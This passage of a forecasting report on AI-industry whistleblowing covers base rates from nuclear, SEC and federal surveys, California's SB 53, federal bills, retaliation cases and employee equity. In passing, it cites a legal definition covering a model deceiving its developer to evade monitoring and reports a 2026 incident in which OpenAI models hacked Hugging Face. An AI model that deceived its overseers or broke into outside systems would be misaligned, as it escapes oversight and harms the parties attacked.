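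Many allegations are about the treatment of people who spoke up. Nationally, the largest category of concerns in 2024 was discrimination, which here means employer retaliation for raising a safety issue. At Saint Lucie, the most common subjects were discouragement from raising concerns (ten), discrimination (six) and the plant's system for correcting problems (five). The rate of 2.2 to 2.7 per 1,000 is therefore too high for someone forecasting only reports of technical dangers.

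The number of reports that the nuclear industry's rate would imply for AI companies depends on which employees are counted. Applied to all 21,000 to 29,000 employees of the frontier companies, the rate would imply about 46 to 78 reports to a regulator each year. Applied only to the 1,300 to 3,700 people likely to know about evaluations, incidents, security or release decisions, it would imply three to ten. The smaller group is probably the better basis for estimating reports about hidden test results, because a typical nuclear worker is closer to safety-critical equipment than a typical AI salesperson is to a safety test. It is too narrow for harms to users, which many more employees can see.

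Even three to ten may be too high. Nuclear workers have a regulator with inspectors at the plants and detailed rules to compare conditions against. Where AI staff have neither, fewer of them will know that something is reportable or expect a useful response. For now, the nuclear rate works better as a rough upper bound than as a central estimate.

### Why tip totals mislead

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives far more reports, but nobody can calculate a rate per employee from them because they come from investors, competitors and members of the public around the world as well as from staff.

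The SEC's totals are also less informative than they look, because two people sent a large share of the tips. They sent roughly 12,000 of the 27,000 or so tips the agency received in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and more than 14,000 of about 24,980 in fiscal 2024. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* put the total without their tips at about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024.

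| Fiscal year | All tips | Without the two senders | People who received awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about 11,000 | – |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | about 11,000 | 47 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 15,000 | 48 |

The headline totals show tips rising by nearly 40% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, but the adjusted totals show no growth in 2024 and a rise of about a third in 2025. A new AI whistleblower office could have the same problem on a smaller scale, with one persistent correspondent accounting for most of its first-year total. Any forecast of tips should state whether it counts messages or senders.

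Only a small share of these tips resembles what an AI insider might send. In 2025, tipsters classed 28% of their tips as market manipulation and 27% as fraudulent securities offerings. Another 11% concerned corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category that would best fit a tip about an AI company misleading investors on a model's safety. That would be about 3,000 tips, but the two prolific senders may have distorted the percentages.

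The SEC gave 48 people awards totaling more than $60 million in 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) describes more than twice as many awards in the latest count, which covers the year to September 2026. This increase isn't evidence that more people are reporting. The SEC makes an award only after an enforcement action has ended and it has reviewed the claim, so the tip may be years old.

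For the same reason, 48 awards divided by 15,000 tips (0.3%) is only a rough lower bound on how often tips help. The agency pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so a tip that leads to a smaller penalty earns nothing. A person can also have an award approved and receive no money because the agency has not yet collected any. An AI office with different rules would have a different lower bound.

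### Samples made up of people who spoke

Some of the best-known whistleblowing research starts from wrongdoing that has already come to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and excluded those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. Further checks left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had started the chain of events that exposed it.

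People or organisations other than the company's management and board exposed 152 of the frauds. Employees acting on their own exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who reveal fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in all other industries. The percentages imply that employees exposed seven of only about 17 health-care cases, so the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 65%. The difference between health care and the other industries was still statistically significant.

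A forecaster can use the 17% to estimate that if someone outside management exposes a major fraud at an AI company, there is perhaps a one in six chance that it will be an employee. The figure may be slightly low because Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator who got the credit.

The 17% is the share of frauds that employees exposed, not the chance that an employee who knows about a fraud will expose it. If 20 employees knew about each of the 152 frauds, about 26 of 3,040 people exposed one, which is less than 1%. With five insiders per fraud, the rate would be 3.4%. Nobody knows the real number of insiders, and the study also leaves out every fraud that stayed hidden or that the company stopped early.

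The problem is worse in a sample that contains only whistleblowers, such as Beri and Baker's 30 well-known cases, where the reporting rate is 100% regardless of the true rate. It also can't show which traits make people report. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their cases. For example, 100 people might report a problem, 87 of them for moral reasons, while another 900 see it and keep quiet. If 80% of the silent group have the same moral worries, people with those worries report at a rate of 11% (87 out of 807) and everyone else at a rate of 7%. If only 30% have them, the rates are 24% and 2%. Moral worries make a modest difference in the first case and a much larger one in the second, but 87% of the whistleblowers have a moral motive in both.

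*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation Against Pharmaceutical Companies* has the same limitation, because everyone interviewed had already gone to court over health-care fraud. Beri and Baker point out that these people also gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to gain money. That makes the 87% more credible as a description of whistleblowers, but neither sample includes people who witnessed wrongdoing and stayed silent, so the two studies can't show what share of witnesses report it.

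Fame adds another distortion, which becomes visible when the same questions have answers from differently chosen samples.

| Sample | Identity hidden | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees who reported something, 2010 | 58% were not identified as the source | 36% of those identified described a reprisal or threat |
| Employees who exposed large corporate frauds | 45% did not identify themselves | 82% of those named said they lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed |
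| Beri and Baker's well-known whistleblowers | 13% sought anonymity | 57–67% |

The definitions differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but only the federal row starts from a random sample of a workforce. It also has the highest share of whistleblowers who stayed unidentified and the lowest retaliation rate. If the unidentified federal employees suffered no reprisals, about 15% of all who reported suffered them. Applying Beri and Baker's 57–67% to an ordinary internal report at an AI company would probably overstate the risk of retaliation several times over. The famous cases may be a better guide for a named researcher who takes a major accusation to the press.

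Beri and Baker's sample is similarly skewed toward external reporting. At least 83% of their whistleblowers eventually reported to an outsider, but in the federal survey no more than about 10% of those who told anyone went to the outside recipients counted above. Someone who tells a supervisor and gets the problem fixed rarely ends up on a list of notable whistleblowers. Other research also finds that whistleblowers tend to move from internal to external channels, so that tendency probably carries over to AI staff, but the proportions don't.

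### What people say they would do

A survey asking AI employees whether they would report a hidden danger would be cheap to run and have a proper denominator, but people who imagine reporting differ from people who do it.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's 2005 meta-analysis of whistleblowing research found that personal traits and circumstances were more strongly related to intending to report than to actually reporting. If a survey suggested that an anonymous hotline would raise reporting by 20 percentage points, a forecaster should therefore expect a smaller rise. The meta-analysis compares the strength of relationships, so it doesn't provide a fixed discount for converting stated intentions into probabilities of reporting.

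In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees, 97% of all respondents said danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report wrongdoing, and 92% said the same of a serious cost to the government. Most witnesses had seen waste, and a third of witnesses put the cost of the activity above $100,000, yet 35% of witnesses told nobody. The difference between the 92% and the 65% of witnesses who told someone is only a loose indication of how far intentions exceed action, because respondents who called a cost important did not necessarily intend to report it.

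There is good reason to expect people to report wrongdoing less often than they say they would. A hypothetical question presents the wrongdoing as fact, but a real witness may have only half the evidence and a manager with a plausible explanation. People risk nothing by answering the question, and they offend no colleagues. They also have to decide only once, while a real insider can keep postponing the decision until it no longer matters.

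People may also misjudge what would motivate them to report. Only 16% of the federal respondents said a cash award would be important. But employees exposed frauds about three times as often in health care, where large rewards were available, as in other industries. Health-care fraud differs from federal waste in many ways, and a small award is a different incentive from a share of a large settlement. Even so, a survey in which AI staff dismissed rewards would be weak evidence that rewards don't work.

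Surveys of intentions are most useful for comparing conditions, such as reporting to the board versus reporting to a regulator. The predicted reporting rate should be based on how often actual witnesses reported. If 80% of the forty informed employees said they would report the omitted finding, taking their answers literally would give a forecast of 32 reports. Using the 30% to 50% range from federal witnesses gives 12 to 20.

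### Which rate to use

The best rate to use depends on the type of report. The best available data are the federal witness data for internal reports and the nuclear figures for reports to a technical regulator. For disclosures to the press, the AI companies' own rate of 0.3 to 0.5 clear cases per 1,000 staff a year is a better starting point than any rate from another industry, even though it is based on few cases. Averaging the rates in the table would be meaningless because their denominators differ.

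| Source | Rate or count | Divided by | Fit to AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | 11.1% saw wrongdoing in a year | All respondents | Poor. Most of it was waste. |
| Same survey | 33% told their supervisor; up to 65% told anyone | Employees who saw wrongdoing | Fair for internal reports. Ambiguous dangers may lower it. |
| Same survey | 2–6% went outside the agency | Employees who saw wrongdoing | Fair where staff know of a trusted outside recipient, otherwise too high. |
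| Same survey | 0.7 per 1,000 a year told the media | All respondents | A rough check only. AI companies attract more press attention. |
| GAO, on the 1983 survey | 31% reported | Employees who knew of misconduct | Useful as a low estimate, but old. |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024–2025 | 2.2–2.7 allegations per 1,000 a year | Workers in nuclear power generation | Good for technical staff with an expert regulator. A ceiling without one. |
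| Dyck and colleagues | 17% exposed by employees (41% in health care, 14% elsewhere) | Large frauds exposed from outside management | Useful only for asking who will expose a major fraud. |
| SEC, fiscal 2025 | About 15,000 tips, excluding two senders | No usable denominator | None for uptake. Helpful for planning how an office handles tips. |
| SEC, fiscal 2025 | 48 award recipients | Mostly tips from earlier years, number unknown | None for uptake. |
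| Beri and Baker | 100%, by construction | People who reported | None for uptake. Good for the order in which people try channels. |

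## Legal protection and reporting channels

The best comparison rates come from federal employees and nuclear workers, who have dedicated offices that take their reports. Federal law forbids their employers from punishing them for using those offices. The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI employees. What they can safely report depends on where they work, their job, whether their employer is publicly traded and, most of all, whether what worries them is illegal.

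### What California's law covers

California is home to about two-thirds of the 50 top AI companies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, so its law probably matters to more insiders than any other. The main statute is California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for certain reports, or to block those reports by contract or company policy. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

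- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk"; or
- the company has broken the transparency rules in the same act.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

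An employee can report a risk before the harm occurs, but needs grounds to think that a single incident could cause 50 casualties. Harms that accumulate one user at a time, such as those from a chatbot that encourages self-harm, don't qualify, however many people they eventually affect.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring. In the earlier estimate for a company of 7,000, the 240 to 440 people in risk, safety research, security and incident response would fit this definition fairly clearly. They make up 3% to 6% of the staff and about half of the people likely to know about evaluations, incidents or release decisions. Engineers who train models and run tests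 are a doubtful case. A recruiter is plainly outside the definition, and an annotation worker who reviews chatbot conversations probably is too. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

Earlier drafts of the law covered more people, but late amendments narrowed eligibility (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could disclose, according to Transformer.

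The list of recipients is also short. A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over that employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A company lawyer who runs a hotline but has no responsibility for safety incidents may not qualify, and journalists and nonprofits do not. This chapter would therefore not have protected the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, after accusing them of sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation, even if they had been reporting a catastrophic danger. The same is true of the sources in all seven clear press cases from 2025 and early 2026, and the press is the only external channel that AI insiders are known to use regularly.

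An older statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, fills part of the gap by protecting employees in any job who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to a manager able to deal with it. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of staff who are not covered employees to use section 1102.5 to report violations of SB 53. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters mainly for reports of dangers that break no law.

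### Dangers that break no law

Many of the things AI staff fear are legal. The 2024 "Right to Warn" signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, when many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. In four of the seven clear press cases, an employee could plausibly have suspected that the company was breaking a law: xAI's handling of requests for child sexual abuse material, xAI's sexual images, Meta's rules on chats with children, and perhaps Meta's benchmark results. It is harder to name a law that OpenAI would have broken in 2025 by shortening its safety tests or holding back economic research, or that xAI would have broken by changing Grok's instructions. Another forecaster might sort the cases differently, but a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would probably miss a large share of them.

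SB 53 reduces this problem by turning some of the companies' promises into legal duties. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An employee who sees the company break one of these rules can report it without showing that anyone is in danger. Violations of a vague framework are harder to identify, so the number of reportable events will depend partly on how precisely each company writes its promises.

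The table applies these rules to several versions of the earlier example, in which managers suppressed a worrying test result. The last column refers to the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. No court has tested any of the answers, which are interpretations of the texts.

| What the employee knows | Who can report it to an official in California | Under the federal bill |
|---|---|---|
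| Managers left a catastrophic-risk finding out of the published report | Any employee, as a violation of SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company responded inadequately |
| The company released a model that its own framework ruled out | Any employee, as a violation of SB 53 | Same condition |
| The company published the finding honestly and its framework allowed the release | Covered employees only, if the danger is catastrophic | Same condition |
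| A chatbot seems to worsen some users' suicidal thoughts | Any employee who suspects a breach of some other law; otherwise nobody | Same condition |

Even the top row is somewhat uncertain, because SB 53 lets companies protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety by redacting what they publish. Companies must describe and justify the redactions, but an employee who notices a missing result may not know whether the company's lawyers approved the omission.

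The bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). SB 53 uses the same phrase with the two adjectives swapped, but it also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. That requirement is almost the only reason SB 53's wording is narrower.

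The federal bill protects a report that a company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger, so the employee may have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that no comparable federal law requires proof of both, and that an employer could cite any cosmetic response as a defence. They recommend deleting the phrase. They write for AIWI and a safety think tank, both of which want a stronger law, but their reading of this clause is hard to fault.

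The July 2026 breakout, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, shows how the two standards differ. It did not trigger California's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). If an OpenAI engineer had seen beforehand that this could happen, SB 53 would have protected them for reporting it only if they were a covered employee and had reason to fear damage on the scale of $1 billion or 50 casualties. The federal bill would have required a specific danger to public safety or national security that managers had already failed to deal with properly.

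In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The request concerns companies' duties rather than whistleblowers, but staff could also report violations of any new duty added to the act. Forecasters should check for amendments before relying on the 2025 text.

### Listed companies, and laws elsewhere

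The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Staff at Google and Meta have long had this protection, and Anthropic's staff gained it when the company listed its shares in 2026. An amendment and a Supreme Court ruling, both described below, extended it to employees of subsidiaries and of contractors.

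The act covers a safety concern only if the company misled investors about it. An Anthropic researcher who learned that managers had hidden a dangerous test result while assuring shareholders that testing had found no problems would have a good claim to protection. A colleague who thought the company had disclosed the result fully but released the model too early would have no claim. But a listed company has to tell investors much more about its business and risks than a private one, so there are more statements that an insider might know to be false.

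Insiders can also take such concerns to the SEC, which accepts tips about private companies as well as public ones. OpenAI whistleblowers did so in 2024. The SEC created a unit for fraud involving emerging technologies in February 2025, but under its current leadership it had charged only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). This record could discourage insiders who are deciding whether a tip is worth the risk.

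The Justice Department runs a newer programme that can pay people who report corporate crimes the government does not already know about. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, expects this condition to make employees more likely to go to the department before telling their employer. Companies also have an incentive to act quickly, because they can often avoid prosecution by reporting themselves within 120 days of an internal complaint.

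Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York is an exception, and an employee there who warns of a danger that breaks no law is probably better protected than a colleague in San Francisco who isn't covered for such a warning.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of its own rules. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so more dangers count as breaches in the EU than in most of the United States. The EU's AI Office opened a secure online reporting tool in late 2025. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but European law would do little to protect them if a Californian employer then fired them.

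Britain never adopted the Directive, although Transformer suggests that many of its protections still apply there. Google DeepMind's staff in London rely instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. That act covers breaches of the law and dangers to anyone's health or safety, even when the danger is not catastrophic, so some of the best-protected insiders at frontier companies may be in London.

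### What Congress has and hasn't done

None of the federal proposals was law by mid-October 2026. Six senators, led by Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and the House has a companion bill. The act had not come to a vote by August 2026.

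In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor on a vote of 50 to 46, according to the watchdog group POGO. POGO expected negotiators to work from the House bill and the text that the Senate committee had approved. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing those two texts on 15 October. Senators could not vote on the amendment without a floor debate, so its best remaining route into law was for the negotiators to add it.

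The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has separate whistleblower protections. In July 2026, House members introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The narrower bill may not have kept the whistleblower protections, so its text needs to be checked. The official record (U.S. Congress, *FRONTIER Act*) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

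This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. The final defence bill is therefore the first thing to check when forecasting reports in 2027. If its text isn't available, a 10% chance that it contains the amendment seems a reasonable guess.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | In force |
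| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any job | Suspected breaches of law | Government agencies, managers | In force |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; inadequate responses to substantial and specific dangers | Attorney General, agencies, Congress, managers | Not passed by mid-October 2026 |

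The federal bill would protect many people whom SB 53 leaves out, because it covers former employees and independent contractors (U.S. Congress). It may not cover outside evaluators, who often test unreleased models under a partnership with the developer but, as Gitau and colleagues point out, may be neither its employees nor its contractors. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, so a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection or show that the breach also involved a substantial and specific danger.

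A federal law could also take protections away. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration has pushed to stop states from regulating AI. If Congress combined new whistleblower rights with a ban on state AI rules, the law might end the transparency duties that currently make much conduct reportable.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A law against retaliation is more useful when retaliation is easier to prove, and SB 53 makes it easier than usual. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. If a jury thought the report had contributed, but also saw a 60% chance that the company would have fired the person anyway, the employee should win, because 60% falls short of clear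 and convincing. The same two-step test applies to claims under section 1102.5, and the federal bill also requires an employee to show only that the report was a contributing factor.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy another California rule, which presumes retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption.

These rules help only if the report was protected, and two recent cases show how hard that can be to establish. Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who rose to a leadership position, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing, but that co-founder Jimmy Ba disregarded this and fired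 Kim in September 2025, just before a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Kim lost the job before SB 53 took effect, so the suit cannot rely on that act's protections for reporting danger. This may explain why it presents a worry about danger as a report of lawbreaking. Kim allegedly warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A court may have to decide whether a warning about future violations counts as a report of lawbreaking, and even if it does, xAI could offer another reason for the dismissal.

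In the other case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch she considered risky and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that her coworkers will conclude that raising concerns could get them fired.

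The timing would fall well within California's 90-day window for presuming retaliation. But if the launch was lawful, objecting to it may not have been a protected report, and the presumption would not apply. Harm to children from a chatbot would also be unlikely to meet SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties in one incident. If she did make a protected report, the case would depend on the discrimination allegation, and the evidence about that is probably inside the company. Outsiders can't tell which account is true. A forecaster keeping a list of cases should record both dismissals as alleged retaliation and not change the entry merely because one side's account is more persuasive.

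In any given year, the chance of a final court ruling that a frontier AI company retaliated against a whistleblower is probably below 5%, even if retaliation is common. Employment suits often take years, many settle privately, and some go to arbitration, where the public may never learn the result.

Richard Moberly's research on early Sarbanes-Oxley cases found that whistleblowers rarely won. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. In many of the dismissed cases, the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, and officials read the law as protecting only the parent company's own employees. Congress extended protection to employees of these subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that the law also covers contractors' employees.

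The early Sarbanes-Oxley failure rates don't apply directly to AI staff. Lawyers now know the law better, Congress has closed the subsidiary gap, and a senior engineer can afford better representation than most complainants could. People with strong cases may also settle before anyone rules, which makes the recorded success rate lower than the true one. The way those early cases failed probably does carry over. SB 53's definition of a covered employee is new, narrow and untested, as the Sarbanes-Oxley definition was, and the first few people to rely on it may lose on coverage before a court considers what happened to them.

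### Whether protection produces more reports

The best evidence that the cost of retaliation affects reporting comes from research on ordinary workers. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees complained more about workplace safety when their state made unemployment benefits more generous. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly, so people have less to fear from speaking up. States changed their benefits for reasons that mostly had little to do with whistleblowing, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of what people say they fear.

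The direction of that result probably applies to AI staff, but the size does not. Gitau and colleagues put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported data, and roughly half of it is equity. Unemployment benefits are trivial next to that. These engineers can also find new work more easily than most people. Kim, for example, was named president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety the week before suing. A rule that protected their shares would be the equivalent of a higher unemployment benefit, but existing statutes do not clearly provide one.

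Legal protection also addresses only one of the reasons people stay silent, which is fear of retaliation. In the 1983 survey, federal employees who had not reported wrongdoing most often said it was because they thought nothing would be done, and even a perfect law against retaliation would not change that belief.

SB 53 justifies only a small upward adjustment for internal reports, perhaps up to 20%, because most people who tell a manager about a problem don't consult a statute first. The effect could be larger for reports to officials, since an insider who contacts the Attorney General is more likely to have taken legal advice. Multiplying the rate expected without protection by 1.2 to 2 seems reasonable there, though both this range and the 20% figure are judgements. Protection may also lead some people to go to officials instead of journalists, so press disclosures could fall while total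 reports rise. That shift would probably be modest, because anonymous sources rely more on secrecy than on law.

### The companies' own channels

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The monthly update could matter more than the anonymity, because it directly addresses the concern that nobody will act.

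OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer criticised the policy for saying little about specific protections and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any resulting court case. Anthropic then prepared to publish its own policy, and The Information later reported that OpenAI had updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps. Neither Alphabet nor Meta told Transformer whether they would publish theirs.

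Staff benefit when companies compete to have the better whistleblowing policy, but a published policy does not show whether anyone uses the channel. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wants companies to publish statistics on how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. These figures would help forecasters more than any policy document, but OpenAI had not committed to publishing them when Transformer wrote about the issue in late 2025.

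Good internal channels probably reduce external reports. According to Transformer, people who contact journalists have usually raised the problem informally, often more than once, and then tried an official route without success. But half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample went to an outsider first. Journalists hear from people for whom other channels didn't work, so their impression probably overstates how many try internal channels first, while Beri and Baker's sample understates it. A forecaster can reasonably assume that most AI insiders will report internally first, but not that as many as 90% will.

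One serious objection to stronger laws is that staff could expose trade secrets under cover of whistleblowing. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against whistleblower provisions on these grounds, according to The Information. The details of a training method can be very valuable to a competitor, and an employee who sincerely believes there is a danger may disclose more than is needed to prove it.

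The companies' objection is much stronger against some proposals than others. SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to weigh the risk to trade secrets before passing a report on, so a competitor would be unlikely to learn anything from one. Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosures to the press or public when other channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent. They acknowledge that protecting direct public disclosure would be unprecedented in American law, and the objection applies fully there. Anthropic criticised the whistleblower provisions in SB 1047 but later openly supported SB 53.

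### What insiders know about their rights

Legal protections cannot change employees' behaviour if employees don't know about them, and an unenforceable contract can silence people as effectively as an enforceable one if they believe it is binding. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the GAO reported in March 2026 that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are. The sponsors of the federal bill make a similar point about AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

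AI staff may be better informed than most workers, since many followed the 2024 dispute at OpenAI closely. But the law is complicated enough that a San Francisco engineer would probably need a lawyer to work out whether the job is covered, whether the concern counts as a catastrophic danger or a violation, and which recipients the law lists.

AIWI has designed a survey that should give a more direct measure. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops them from raising one, how they judge a concern and which channels they would use. Coventry University's ethics board approved it. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI plans to screen out impostors by asking questions that only an insider could answer and removing responses that contradict each other.

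People who have seen something troubling are more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's survey, so the results will probably overstate the share of the whole workforce who know of a concern. These people are also more likely to have looked up their company's policy, so if 40% of respondents said they didn't know whether a policy existed, the true share would probably be higher. Because every question is optional, each percentage may have a different denominator.

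SB 53 should improve knowledge among some staff in the meantime. A developer must either display a notice of covered employees' rights at work, with equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and obtain an acknowledgement. The written notice also tells employees that the company considers their jobs covered, which is one of the hardest things to determine from the act. Developers don't have to notify employees who aren't covered.

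In the earlier example, forty informed employees each had a 0.5% chance of going to a regulator, so the forecast was an 18% chance of at least one report. Suppose that 20 of them are covered, and that the notices raise their chance to 1.1%, the share of federal witnesses who went to the Office of Special Counsel. The expected number of reports rises from 0.2 to 0.32, and the chance of at least one becomes 1 − (0.989²⁰ × 0.995²⁰), or about 27%. If all forty received the notice and responded the same way, the chance would be about 36%.

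## Equity, exit agreements and rewards

Whistleblower laws deal mainly with dismissal and lost pay. Many employees of frontier AI companies hold most of their wealth in their company's shares, so salary is a small part of what they could lose by reporting.

### How shares affect the decision

Companies usually grant shares that an employee earns gradually, often over four years. The part already earned has "vested". Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic 18 months ago with a grant now worth $10 million. About $3.75 million has vested and $6.25 million has not. If Anthropic fires the researcher, the unvested shares normally lapse without any special penalty clause, as they do whenever anyone leaves.

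Vesting also encourages delay. Each extra month at work is worth about $208,000 to this researcher, who therefore has a reason every month to put off a risky report until the next.

The net loss may be smaller than $6.25 million, because another AI company might hire the researcher and grant new shares. If the new shares were worth half as much, the loss would be about $3.1 million. But reporting can make such a job harder to get. It harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57% of the well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample.

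Vested shares belong to the employee, but at an unlisted company they are hard to sell. Staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale on terms the company controls. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this gives the company leverage over people even after their shares have vested, since it could require anyone who wants to sell to sign a broad confidentiality agreement.

A report may also lower the share price. A 5% fall would take $500,000 off the researcher's $10 million, and $5 million off the holdings of an early employee with $100 million. Colleagues would lose money too, which would give them a reason to resent the report.

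It is unclear whether a safety warning would have this effect. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic about ten weeks before the company listed its shares, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, one of the colleagues who endorsed Coxon's criticisms, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. General warnings may cost shareholders little when the company's own leaders make similar ones. Proof that managers had hidden a test result could cost shareholders much more, because it could lead to lawsuits and fines.

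### What staff own and what they can sell

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an initial sale at $83 each. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the prospectus listed about 1.77 billion shares under employee stock options, which let the holder buy shares at a fixed price, and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest. At $83 a share, that comes to an average of $43.9 million for each of the company's 5,300 or so employees.

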